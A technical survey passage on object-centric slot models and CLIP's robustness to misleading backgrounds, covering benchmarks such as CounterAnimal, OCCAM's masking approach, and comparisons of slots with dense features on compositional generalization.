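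Their model, DINOSAUR, rebuilds features instead of pixels. It passes the image through a frozen copy of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, and trains the slots and decoder to minimise

‖y − h‖²,

where h is the grid of DINO's patch vectors and y is the decoder's reconstruction of it. DINO gives similar vectors to different parts of the same object, so grouping patches by object makes the grid easier to rebuild.

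Seitzer and colleagues also tested whether the improvement came from the pretrained encoder or from the new target. When the model used a DINO encoder but reconstructed pixels, its masks came out as stripes. When it reconstructed DINO features instead, it found objects about as well with an encoder trained from scratch as with a pretrained one. On COCO, mean best overlap (mBO), the average IoU between each true mask and the predicted mask that fits it best, was 27.9 with the encoder trained from scratch and 27.7 with the pretrained one. DINOSAUR's ability to find objects therefore comes largely from the features it learns to reconstruct, and a fair baseline needs access to the same features. Even k-means clustering of DINO's patch vectors, without any slots, found objects better than the earlier slot models.

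An mBO of 28 also means that the masks are rough. This is partly because their resolution is only 14 by 14 patches. Switching to a Transformer decoder that rebuilds the patches one after another raised the score to 31.6, but this decoder tends to put several objects of the same class into one slot.

### Why slots might make a model more robust

The argument that slots help under distribution shift has four premises:

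1. A shift often changes the background or the combination of objects but leaves the objects themselves as they were.
2. Slots isolate objects, so an unchanged object has nearly the same slot vector in a new scene.
3. The task depends on only a few of the objects.
4. The part of the model that reads the slots uses those few and ignores the rest.

If all four are true, a classifier gives the same answer for a cow on a beach as for a cow in a pasture.

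The first premise fails when a shift changes the objects themselves, as blur, a new drawing style and adversarial perturbations do. The argument therefore covers only unusual backgrounds and new combinations.

Slots may also fail to isolate objects, partly because it's often unclear what counts as one object. *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chair, which a model could represent as a single object, as a back, a seat and legs, or as many small surfaces. The reconstruction loss doesn't specify which is right. It also gives a model little reason to separate things that always occur together. If every cow in the training images stands on grass, one slot for "cow on grass" may reconstruct the images just as well as two separate slots would.

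A slot can contain information about the background even when its mask is perfect. A Vision Transformer's patch vectors draw on the whole image, so the vectors for a cow on a beach may already contain information about the beach before Slot Attention groups them. A direct test of whether slots isolate objects therefore has to change one part of the scene and measure how much the slots for the other parts change.

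The assumption that only a few objects matter is false for tasks that concern the whole scene. A model that distinguishes beaches from pastures needs the background that the cow classifier should ignore. Answering questions about how objects relate to each other also requires several slots at once.

Slot Attention does not make a classifier ignore the background. A classifier that receives all the slots can learn to rely on the grass slot if grass predicts the label during training. Relying on similar cues probably made CLIP less robust when researchers fitted a new final layer to its unchanged encoder. Slots make it easier to separate the relevant evidence from the rest, but whether the classifier does so depends on how it is trained.

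### Early tests on synthetic scenes

Dittadi and colleagues tested whether slots isolate objects by changing one part of a scene and checking the others. They trained four object-centric models, including Slot Attention, on five sets of synthetic images. For comparison, they trained variational autoencoders, which compress the whole image into one vector and rebuild it from that. In total they trained 250 models, and they applied these changes only at test time:

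| Change | Effect on how well the models separated the objects |
|---|---|
| One object gets a new colour | Usually little or none |
| A triangle appears, a shape absent from training | Usually little or none |
| One object gets the texture of Hokusai's *Great Wave* | Moderate loss in some cases |
| A grey square hides part of the scene | Usually a small loss |
| The scene contains more objects than in training | Similar to the grey square |
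| The image is cropped and enlarged | Often a large loss |

They also trained small networks to predict each object's properties, such as its shape and position, from the slots. When one object changed, predictions for the unchanged objects stayed about as accurate as before, which supports the premise that slots isolate objects. Predictions for the changed object often became much worse. Retraining the small networks on the changed scenes hardly helped, so the slot itself had probably lost information about the object.

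Changes to the whole scene also made the predictions less accurate, and retraining recovered only a little of the lost accuracy. A model could therefore still separate the objects behind a grey square but describe them less accurately.

These experiments leave much of the robustness argument untested. The properties of the objects in the training images were independent of each other, so the small networks had no spurious cue to learn. None of the changes replaced the background. The autoencoders also did too badly on ordinary images for a clear comparison under shift, so the experiments don't show that slots are more robust than other representations.

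*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) tested background changes on models that plan a robot's actions by predicting their results. In a simulated pushing task, a slot model did best when the objects' appearance changed, but every model, with or without slots, had difficulty with a new background colour. On a second task, the slot model stayed close to its usual success rate. All the models failed when an object's shape changed, because shape affects how the object moves when the robot touches it. The slot model's pretrained DINO features seem to explain most of its robustness to appearance changes, since a model that used the same features without slots lost only a moderate amount of accuracy.

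### When slots provably handle new combinations

*Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady et al., 2023) proves that a model's slots will correctly separate familiar objects in new combinations if the images, the training data and the model all meet certain conditions. Under these conditions, a model that has seen red squares in some images and blue triangles in others will separate the two correctly in an image that contains both.

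The images must come from a smooth process that turns a description of each object into pixels, and different descriptions must produce different images. Each pixel may depend on only one object at a time, and the pixels of one object must share information, so that the object can't be split into independent parts.

The training images must include every possible state of each object, including its position, size and colour, but not every combination of states. The set of combinations they cover must be convex, meaning that if it includes two scenes, it also includes every scene on the straight line between their descriptions.

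On the training images, the model's decoder must likewise let only one slot affect each pixel. It must also be additive, which means that it draws each slot separately and adds up the results:

image = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + … + φ_K(z_K).

Here φₖ is the function that draws slot zₖ. Its output does not depend on the other slots, so if the decoder draws a slot correctly in one scene, it will also draw that slot correctly in every new combination.

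This guarantees that the decoder works on new combinations, but not that the encoder does. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore add a consistency loss. They take slots from two training images, mix them into a new combination z′, draw the corresponding image with the decoder f, and pass that image back through the encoder g. The loss is the average of

‖g(f(z′)) − z′‖²,

which is zero if the encoder recovers exactly the slots that went into the image. The guarantee holds if this loss and the ordinary reconstruction loss both reach zero.

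Standard Slot Attention doesn't meet these conditions. The softmax over its masks lets one slot affect how much of another is visible, and its random starting values mean that the same image can produce different slots. Wiedemer and colleagues corrected these points one at a time, using images of two simple shapes on a black background. They measured how much of the variation in the objects' true properties could be predicted from the slots, where 1 is perfect. They also measured how well the model rebuilt the images:

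| Version | Properties, new combinations | Reconstruction, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Slot Attention | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| With additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| With consistency loss as well | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| With fixed starting values as well | 0.94 | 0.92 |

All versions scored 0.99 on familiar combinations, so the weakness didn't show up on ordinary test images. The additive decoder helped little on its own, and most of the improvement came after training the encoder on mixed scenes.

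Photographs violate the theorem's conditions when one object stands in front of another. If a cow hides part of a fence, the pixels along the cow's outline depend on the positions of both. Wiedemer and colleagues left such images out of their experiment, and they don't present the theorem as a method for handling real scenes. The theorem also doesn't cover objects whose appearance is new, because it requires every state of each object to occur in training.

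### How many slots to use

The number of slots is normally fixed before training. Locatello and colleagues used seven slots for scenes with up to six objects, but a photograph may contain two objects or several dozen. With too few slots, some objects have to share a slot, and with too many, a single object may be split across several.

The best number of slots also depends on which objects are included in the evaluation. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained DINOSAUR with 7 and with 35 slots. On COCO, using 35 slots instead of 7 lowered mBO from 28.0 to 22.9 and nearly halved ARI. On PACO, which labels objects and their parts, it raised mBO for whole objects from 18.2 to 23.1.

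The simplest remedy is to discard unused slots. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) does this after training by removing every slot whose average attention is close to zero. This saves computation, but it cannot rejoin an object split between two active slots.

*MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove such duplicates. It keeps a list of 512 prototypes, vectors that stand for kinds of objects found across the training images. After a first pass of Slot Attention, it matches each slot to the nearest prototype. If several slots match the same prototype, it keeps only one of them, and a second pass starts from the prototypes that remain. On COCO, this raised the mBO from 27.7 with standard Slot Attention to 29.5. Without removing duplicates, the score was 28.5, so this step accounts for about half of a small gain. However, two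 real cows may also match the same prototype and end up in one slot.

Ouyang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *QASA*, select slots by how concentrated their attention is. A slot wins a patch if it has the largest share of it, and its quality is

quality = attention on the patches it wins / all its attention.

In the cow example, slot A wins the head and the body in the first round. Its quality is (0.69 + 0.60) / 1.60 = 0.81 in that round and rises to 0.99 in the second. During training, QASA adds slots in order of quality until they cover 80% of the patches, skipping any slot that mostly repeats the others. Only the selected slots contribute much to the reconstruction. At test time, all the slots compete, and those that win no patches drop out.

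The table compares QASA's mBO with that of SPOT, a strong method with a fixed number of slots:

| Images | SPOT | QASA |
|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 35.0 | 36.7 |
| Pascal VOC photographs | 48.3 | 49.7 |
| MOVi-C, synthetic, 3 to 10 objects | 47.3 | 46.9 |
| MOVi-E, synthetic, 11 to 23 objects | 40.1 | 39.1 |

QASA does slightly better on photographs and slightly worse on synthetic scenes, where the number of objects varies less and a well-chosen fixed number of slots works well. QASA still needs a maximum number of slots, but setting it far too high does little harm. On MOVi-E, 64 slots gave an mBO of 38.7. These tests used ordinary images, so they don't show whether a flexible number of slots helps under distribution shift.

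The weighted mean inside Slot Attention causes a further problem when the number of objects changes. A slot that covers 3 identical patches gets the same mean as one that covers 300 of them, so the update doesn't show how much of the image the slot covers. Krimmel, Achterhold and Stueckler (2024), in *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention*, prove that no formula can reliably recover this amount from the mean. They replace the mean with a sum divided by the total number of patches, which preserves the amount. With this small change, models separated objects better in scenes with more objects than they had seen in training.

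Letting the number of slots vary does not settle whether a chair should be one object or several. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues tried to represent both levels, with one set of slots for objects and another for their parts. On PACO, the two versions of their model found only 2.2% and 1.7% of the labelled parts at an IoU of at least 0.5. The part slots were sometimes more useful than the object slots for captioning and question answering, but the original DINOv2 patches worked better than either.

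## Misleading backgrounds and classifying the object alone

Slots are meant to help a classifier ignore the background. A more direct way is to cut the object out of the image and give CLIP only the cutout. This can help a great deal, but the best published results use the true label to decide which object to cut out. The benefit also depends on how many of CLIP's errors come from backgrounds, which is probably fewer than the main benchmark suggests.

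### CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test set called CounterAnimal to measure how much CLIP relies on backgrounds. They argued that earlier test sets were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet models and could miss CLIP's own. For each animal, they collected 300 to 800 photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They removed photographs that were unclear or in which the animal was mostly hidden, and labelled the background of each remaining one as one of 14 types, such as snow, grass or water.

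Next, they measured one CLIP model's accuracy on each background and kept the animals for which it varied by more than five points. They put photographs with the background where CLIP did best in an "easy" group and those with the background where it did worst in a "hard" group. The final set has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 animals. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but only 41.8% in trees.

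The table shows average accuracy when each model chooses among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ViT-B and ViT-L are a medium-sized and a large Vision Transformer, and the number after the slash is the width of a patch in pixels:

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the photographs | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
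| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, a filtered set | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| Conventional ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

All the CLIP models did worse on the hard group. Larger encoders lost less accuracy, but more data of the same kind hardly helped. A ViT-B/16 model trained on LAION-400M lost 20.9 points, and one trained on a version with two billion pairs lost 20.0. One trained on two billion carefully filtered pairs lost only 14.4. As in the earlier experiments on CLIP's training data, the kind of data mattered more than the amount.

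### Does CLIP rely on backgrounds more than other classifiers?

The conventional classifier loses less accuracy than the CLIP model of the same size, and Wang and colleagues concluded that ImageNet models are more robust to these spurious cues. But a CLIP model chose the photographs, so the test targets CLIP's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues also built a second version in which ResNet-50, the conventional ImageNet classifier, chose the easy and hard groups. The drops, rounded to whole points, changed considerably:

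| Model | Drop when CLIP chose | Drop when ResNet-50 chose |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (LAION-400M) | 30 | 20 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 17 | 17 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 15 | 28 |
| Conventional ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 10 | 18 |

Each of the two models used to select the photographs did much worse on the ones selected with it. CLIP and ImageNet models therefore have different weaknesses, as expected from their different training data, but results on CounterAnimal can't show which kind relies more on backgrounds. *From What to How* (2025) identified over 220 failure cases by examining CLIP's internal components. In that study, CLIP resisted spurious cues better than linear classifiers did, but was significantly worse at handling ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and images that contained text.

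### Why captions don't prevent the problem

Wang and colleagues argue that CLIP's training loss does not ensure that the model learns from captions which part of an image is the animal. They analysed a simplified CLIP with linear encoders, in which each image has one feature for the object and one for the background. If the background almost always agrees with the label during training and is prominent enough, the model learns to match the background with the caption. They prove that the model then misclassifies about half or more of the images in which the background and the label disagree.

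They also fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 on objects from nine classes against coloured backgrounds. In training, 80% of the images in each class had the same colour. At test time, each class appeared on colours that had gone with other classes:

| Version | Accuracy on training colours | Accuracy on other classes' colours |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| CLIP's loss, captions name the object | 97.9% | 21.0% |
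| CLIP's loss, captions name the object and the colour | 97.1% | 1.7% |
| Conventional classifier | 94.8% | 1.3% |

Random guessing would score 11%, so the last two models mostly followed the colour. Naming the background in the caption didn't help CLIP separate it from the object. Accuracy here was higher with captions that named only the object, but when Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 encoder, all the fine-tuned models scored below 6% on the other classes' colours.

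### Which parts of the image cause the errors

A drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds doesn't prove that the background caused it. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined the cause more directly by hiding parts of the image from CLIP. Their method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), groups similar patch vectors into regions with k-means clustering. CLIP collects information from all the patches in a special vector called the class token, which then represents the whole image. CCI stops the class token from reading one region at a time and measures how much the similarity between the image and the text falls:

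importance of region k = s − sₖ

Here s is the similarity with all regions visible and sₖ is the similarity with region k hidden. If hiding the water makes an image much less similar to "water snake", the water was important to that prediction.

Agarwal and colleagues applied CCI to CLIP's predicted classes and used a segmentation model to check whether the important regions lay on the object or the background. On CounterAnimal, CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused 6.2% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard ones. These errors amount to 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, so they explain only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. Confusion between similar classes, such as jaguars and cheetahs, accounted for 60.4% of the errors on CounterAnimal.

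This probably underestimates the effect of the background. If CLIP mistakes a polar bear on grass for a brown bear, the most important region may be the bear, even if the grass changed the answer. CCI also can't detect that CLIP would have answered correctly if the bear had been on snow, because it only measures regions in the image.

To vary the background on its own, Agarwal and colleagues created COVAR. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 different settings. CLIP ViT-B/16 lost 23.8 points on average compared with the original images. Some classes lost almost nothing, while others lost more than 50 points. They then changed other properties, such as the object's size and the viewpoint, which gave 396,000 images in all, and tested 18 versions of CLIP and its successors. The table gives results for four of them:

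| Model | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Share of errors due to background | Accuracy, changed object size | Share of errors due to background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 15.6% | 25.0% | 33.9% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 56.5% | 17.1% | 28.3% | 30.1% |
| SigLIP 2, larger encoder | 63.3% | 25.3% | 36.9% | 42.3% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, filtered data, high resolution | 65.2% | 15.9% | 39.3% | 30.4% |

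Changing the object's size was the hardest test, and background errors became more common as objects got smaller. A new viewpoint also lowered accuracy sharply but hardly changed the share of background errors. SigLIP 2, a newer model, was more accurate than OpenAI's models on new backgrounds, but the background misled it on about 9% of all images, compared with 7% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

Some of the accuracy loss on COVAR may come from the image editing. *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2025) introduced a different way to change backgrounds because existing methods gave too little control or distorted the objects. But backgrounds also mislead CLIP in ordinary photographs. In one example from the 2026 supplement to *Concept Regions Matter*, CLIP mistook a car in water for a ship, and CCI traced the error to the water and sky.

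### Objects away from the centre

CLIP can also overlook an object because of where it is. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in the CLIP family on 418 photographs of a small object on, under or beside a piece of furniture. The models had to choose between four descriptions, and the correct one named both objects. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 chose correctly for 94.2% of the photographs with the small object on the furniture, near the centre, but for 76.7% of the others. This 17.5-point gap was the smallest among the 17 models, and the largest was 56 points.

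Position explains only part of these gaps, because moving an object under a table may also change how large or visible it is. In a more controlled test, Chew and colleagues placed small pictures of equal size on textured backgrounds, either in the central cell of a 7 by 7 grid or at its edge. Four models were only 2.1 to 4.5 percentage points less accurate at the edge. But they recognised just 17% to 35% of the central pictures, so these drops were 11% to 18% of their central accuracy.

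CLIP's patch vectors still represent the missing objects. In the models that Chew and colleagues examined, the class token attended mostly to the centre of the image, while other tokens still attended to objects near the edge. To see which objects remained in the final vector, they approximated it as a weighted sum of CLIP's text vectors for individual words. "Dog" was among the words with the highest weights when a dog stood in the middle of a table, but not when it stood near the edge of the image.

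They also tried to correct this without retraining. If A₀ⱼ is the attention that the class token pays to patch j in the last layer, the new attention is

A₀ⱼ / Σₖ A₀ₖ, with the sum taken over the patches only.

This removes the class token's attention to itself and shares it among the patches. In the furniture photographs, accuracy on off-centre objects rose by an average of 8.9 points across four models. In the grid test, the average gap between centre and edge stayed at 3.4 points, which makes sense because the formula raises attention to all patches by the same proportion and does not move any from the centre to the edge.

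### How OCCAM classifies the object alone

OCCAM (Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks) separates the object from its background before CLIP encodes it. Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, designed it to test whether isolating objects makes classification more robust. It needs no training beyond that of the models it combines:

1. A segmentation or slot model divides the image into masks. OCCAM discards tiny or highly fragmented masks and those that reach most of the image's corners and sides, which are probably background.
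2. For each remaining mask, OCCAM paints everything outside it grey, crops the image to a square around the masked region and enlarges the result.
3. CLIP encodes each crop separately and compares it with the class names.
4. A selection rule picks the crop most likely to show the foreground object, and CLIP's prediction for that crop becomes the answer.

Slots can contain information about the background even when their masks are perfect. If the mask is accurate, OCCAM avoids this by hiding the background before CLIP encodes the object.

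The crop also centres and enlarges the object. The COVAR and centre-bias results suggest that this could help CLIP even with the original background still visible, so some of OCCAM's gains may come from the crop rather than from removing misleading backgrounds.

### Segmentation masks compared with slot masks

Rubinstein and colleagues compared masks from two models. HQES (High-Quality Entity Segmentation) outlines objects without naming them. FT-Dinosaur is a later version of DINOSAUR, the slot model that reconstructs DINO features, and it divided each image into five slots. They found that segmentation models separated objects far better than slot models on object-discovery benchmarks, even on kinds of images the segmentation models had not been trained on.

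This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of slots, because HQES learned from labelled masks while slot models learn to find objects without them. Segmentation models are still the better choice for someone who only needs good masks. SAM scored higher than HQES on mean best overlap, but Rubinstein and colleagues used HQES because they could confirm that its training data excluded the test sets with misleading backgrounds.

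They then tested classification on four datasets. Waterbirds contains land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) had already shown that such backgrounds mislead CLIP, which recognised 88.3% of the water birds on water but 70.1% of those on land. UrbanCars combines urban and country cars with backgrounds and additional objects, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The ImageNet-9 version they used puts objects from nine broad categories on backgrounds from other categories. The ImageNet-D subset they used contains generated images of objects in unexpected places, such as plates in a swimming pool.

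The table gives results for CLIP ViT-L/14. The scores are worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and UrbanCars and ordinary accuracy for the other two:

| Input to CLIP | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 83.6% | 87.2% | 91.9% | 17.6% |
| Slot mask, chosen without the label | 83.8% | 95.2% | 84.0% | 52.4% |
| HQES mask, chosen without the label | 86.8% | 95.2% | 88.6% | 60.4% |
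| Slot mask, chosen with the true label | 92.1% | 98.4% | 93.8% | 57.7% |
| HQES mask, chosen with the true label | 96.0% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 68.0% |

With the same selection rule, HQES masks do at least as well as slot masks in every case. In this test, FT-Dinosaur supplies only the masks and CLIP encodes the regions, so the results don't measure how useful the slot vectors are.

### Why the true label inflates the results

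The highest scores come from a selection rule that uses the image's true label, which a user wouldn't have. The rule, which Rubinstein and colleagues call "class-aided", picks the crop to which CLIP gives the highest probability of that label.

This can raise accuracy even if CLIP can't recognise the object. Suppose there are two classes, each image has five crops, and CLIP's prediction for each crop is an independent coin toss. If CLIP predicts the true class for at least one crop, the rule will pick such a crop. CLIP gets all five crops wrong with a probability of only 1/32, so the method would reach 97% accuracy by chance. Predictions for crops from the same real image aren't independent, so the effect is smaller in practice, but the bias is always towards the right answer.

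Rubinstein and colleagues checked for this bias on Waterbirds, where accurate masks of the birds exist. In a random sample of 100 images, the class-aided rule picked something other than the bird only five times. CLIP scored 96.7% with the accurate masks and 96.0% with class-aided selection. The 96.0% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how well CLIP would do on Waterbirds if another method had already located the bird. The check covers only Waterbirds, and the bias could be larger for images that offer more masks to choose from.

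The label-free rule uses five CLIP models and picks the crop about which they are most certain on average. It measures uncertainty as entropy,

H = −Σ p · ln p, with the sum taken over all classes,

where p is the probability that a model gives to a class. Suppose a photograph shows a cow on a beach with a boat behind it. If the models give the cow's crop a 60% probability of "cow" and 40% of "horse", its entropy is 0.67. If they give the boat's crop a 95% probability of "boat" and 5% of "cow", its entropy is 0.20, so the rule selects the boat. The classification of that crop is correct, but the answer for the photograph is wrong.

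Label-free selection keeps most of the gain on ImageNet-D and UrbanCars, but only about a quarter of it on Waterbirds. It makes CLIP worse on ImageNet-9, where CLIP already classified 91.9% of the images correctly. That left little to gain, and choosing the wrong crop hides the labelled object completely. CLIP did so badly on the original ImageNet-D images that even imperfect selection helped.

Results from AlphaCLIP support this explanation. AlphaCLIP is a version of CLIP that takes a mask as an additional input but still receives the whole image. With HQES masks and label-free selection, its accuracy rose from 90.2% to 91.2% on ImageNet-9 and from 23.5% to 44.7% on ImageNet-D. The ImageNet-D gain was smaller than with grey backgrounds. Keeping the background visible limits the damage from choosing the wrong mask, but the background can still mislead the model.

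The two selection rules seem almost equally good at ranking masks. On ImageNet photographs, the class-aided rule scored a mask of the main object above another mask 90.1% of the time, and the entropy rule did so 89.6% of the time. But OCCAM uses only the highest-scoring mask, so an otherwise good ranking doesn't help if a background region comes first. Using a single CLIP model to choose the crop with the highest probability for any class lowered the Waterbirds score to 78.6%, below CLIP's score on whole images.

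The choice of rule also changes how OCCAM compares with methods that train a classifier to resist spurious cues. On Waterbirds, CoBalT, which discovers concepts without labels, scores 90.6%, and DFR, which retrains a classifier's last layer, scores 91.8%. Both use ResNet-50, an older and smaller encoder than CLIP ViT-L/14. OCCAM beats them with class-aided selection, but its label-free score of 86.8% is lower than both. On UrbanCars, its label-free score of 95.2% is higher than the best earlier result of 90.8%, though the larger encoder may explain part of the difference.

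### CounterAnimal without the backgrounds

OCCAM can also test whether backgrounds cause the accuracy gap on CounterAnimal. If they were the only cause, removing them should make CLIP equally accurate on both groups. Rubinstein and colleagues call the groups "common" and "counter", the names used on the dataset's project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* Removing backgrounds with HQES masks shrank the gap for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 from 15.0 to 8.5 points. Label-free selection left a similar gap of 8.8 points, so this finding does not depend on the class-aided rule.

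Rubinstein and colleagues concluded that the hard photographs are probably more difficult for reasons other than their backgrounds, which would account for roughly 8 to 10 points of the gap. For two models trained on filtered data, the gap hardly changed when OCCAM removed the background, staying at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 points for a larger model. Filtered data may therefore have made these models rely less on backgrounds, leaving a gap that comes mainly from the difficulty of the photographs.

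Pose is one likely difficulty. A flamingo photographed against water is usually standing, while one photographed against the sky is usually flying. Agarwal and colleagues also noticed that poses differ between the two groups. Painting the sky grey removes the unusual background, but the bird is still in an unusual pose.

Wang and colleagues published CounterAnimal before either criticism, but one of their checks supports a role for the background. They searched LAION-5B, a public collection of web images used to train some CLIP models, for images that closely matched each animal's name and counted the backgrounds. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list. CLIP would therefore have had more opportunity to associate those backgrounds with the animals, but the same images would also have given it more examples of the poses that go with those backgrounds.

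OCCAM and CCI differ on how much of the gap is due to the background. In OCCAM, removing the background eliminates 6.5 of the 15.0 points, or 43% of the gap, whereas CCI attributes only about 10% of the gap to it. The experiments used different CLIP models, but the methods also measure different things. OCCAM removes every influence of the background, including cases where it only decides between two similar animals, while CCI attributes an error to the background only if the most important regions lie there. OCCAM may underestimate the effect if its masks are less accurate on the hard photographs, since poor masks would create new errors there. Even perfect masks would leave part of the gap if the hard group contains more unusual poses.

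## Slots compared with dense features on new combinations and visual questions

OCCAM takes only masks from a slot model and uses CLIP to encode each region, so it doesn't test the slot vectors. Two studies from 2026 did test them, by giving either slots or dense features to a second network, the reader, which answered questions about the image. In one study, slots often did better on new combinations of properties in rendered scenes, while in the other, dense features did better on almost every test with photographs.

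Both studies concern binding, which means attaching each property to the right object. If a model represented a scene by adding up one vector per property, a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere would get the same vector (red + cube + blue + sphere) as one with a blue cube and a red sphere. Dense features can distinguish the two scenes because an object's colour and shape appear in the same patches. Slots are meant to make binding even easier by collecting everything about one object in one vector.

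### New combinations in rendered scenes

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, rendered scenes in three synthetic worlds. In CLEVRTex, an object has one of 8 shapes, 3 sizes and 8 materials, which makes 192 possible objects. They kept 20% of these for the test and trained on scenes built from 80% (easy), 40% (medium) or 20% (hard) of the possible objects. Every test object was therefore absent from the training scenes, although each of its properties appeared in them. The other two worlds are Super-CLEVR, which contains vehicles, and MOVi-C, which contains household items.

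Each training set had 40,000 images with about 42 questions per image. The reader was a small transformer trained from scratch, with either two or five layers, and it chose its answer from a fixed list. It received either 256 patch vectors from DINOv2 or seven slots from DINOSAUR, the slot model that reconstructs such patch vectors. The table shows accuracy on new combinations in CLEVRTex:

| Reader | Image input | Easy | Medium | Hard |
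|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | DINOv2 patches | 69.5% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Two layers | 7 slots | 76.5% | 71.2% | 55.6% |
| Five layers | DINOv2 patches | 85.4% | 70.3% | 55.4% |
| Five layers | 7 slots | 82.5% | 73.3% | 55.5% |
| Five layers | 11 slots | 85.7% | 74.3% | 56.8% |
| Five layers | True object properties | 99.2% | 97.5% | 76.2% |
| Five layers | No image | 42.0% | 41.8% | 41.4% |

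With the small reader, slots led by 7.0, 12.3 and 5.6 points on the easy, medium and hard sets (calculated before rounding). With the larger reader, dense features scored higher on the easy set, and the slots' lead shrank to 3.0 points on the medium set and 0.1 on the hard set. Using 11 slots instead of 7 closed the gap on the easy set and added little computation.

In the row with the true object properties, the reader received a perfect description of every object and still answered only 76.2% of the hard questions correctly. This shows how far a better image representation could help. Part of the difficulty lies in the reader, which must generalize from a fifth of the possible objects to the rest.

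Slots had by far their largest advantage on CLEVRTex. In the other two worlds, the results with the small reader ranged from a 0.3-point lead for dense features to a 1.6-point lead for slots. With the larger reader, dense features led by up to 3.5 points on the easy and medium sets, and the two were practically tied on the hard sets. Slots built on SigLIP 2 features followed much the same pattern.

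### How much of the lead comes from the slots

With the small reader, slots also led by 5.1, 6.3 and 2.8 points on familiar objects in CLEVRTex. A model that answers more questions correctly in general will usually do better on new combinations too, so about half of the slots' lead on new combinations is a general advantage.

The best evidence that slots help specifically with new combinations comes from the medium set with the larger reader, where slots scored lower than dense features on familiar objects (89.9% against 93.4%) but higher on new ones (73.3% against 70.3%). On the medium sets of Super-CLEVR and MOVi-C, however, dense features were slightly ahead on both familiar and new objects.

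Slots could also have an advantage only because seven vectors are easier to read than 256. To test this, Kapl and colleagues added a layer that was trained with the reader to compress the DINOv2 patches into seven vectors. With the larger reader, this scored 78.9%, 67.9% and 53.8% on CLEVRTex, all below the slots' scores. Seven k-means clusters of the patches did far worse, scoring 52.7% on the easy set, but 128 clusters came much closer to the score of the full set of patches.

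However, the compressed versions didn't receive the same training as the slots. Kapl and colleagues trained a separate slot model on the images of each training set for 300,000 steps before passing its output to any reader. DINOv2 had no such training on the rendered worlds. Kapl and colleagues also tried replacing Slot Attention with ordinary cross-attention during this first stage, which would have separated the effect of the slots from that of the extra training. The replacement worked poorly, but they couldn't tell whether the design was unsuitable or needed more tuning.

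Slots have a clearer practical advantage when computation or data is limited. Each training step of the reader takes about four times as much computation with 256 patches as with seven slots. On the easy version of Super-CLEVR, dense features needed 1.5 times as much computation as slots to match the slots' best score, and finished 3.5 points ahead after using three times as much. These figures exclude the computation used to train the slot model. On the easy version of MOVi-C, the larger reader did better with slots until the training set reached its full 40,000 images.

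Kapl and colleagues also tested MOVi-C scenes with unfamiliar backgrounds. Accuracy hardly changed with either slots or dense features, probably because nothing in training linked backgrounds to answers. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether slots protect a downstream model from spurious cues.

### Slots as input to a language model

In *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) fed image vectors from photographs to pretrained language models. They trained a small network to convert the vectors into inputs for the language model, then trained both on a large set of questions and instructions about images. They could then test the system on many benchmarks without retraining it.

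They compared seven slots with 196 DINOv2 patches and included a control in which random noise replaced the image. The table gives accuracy with Qwen2-7B, the larger of their two language models. The third column shows mFRESA, their own slot model, which learns to reconstruct pixels, edges and DINOv2 features together:

| Test | Noise | DINOSAUR slots | mFRESA slots | DINOv2 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
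| Is a named object present? (POPE) | 65.1% | 82.5% | 82.7% | 83.3% |
| Unusual textures and backgrounds (OOD-CV) | 51.0% | 56.7% | 57.3% | 58.4% |
| Choose between two similar captions (SugarCrepe) | 53.3% | 78.2% | 83.2% | 88.1% |
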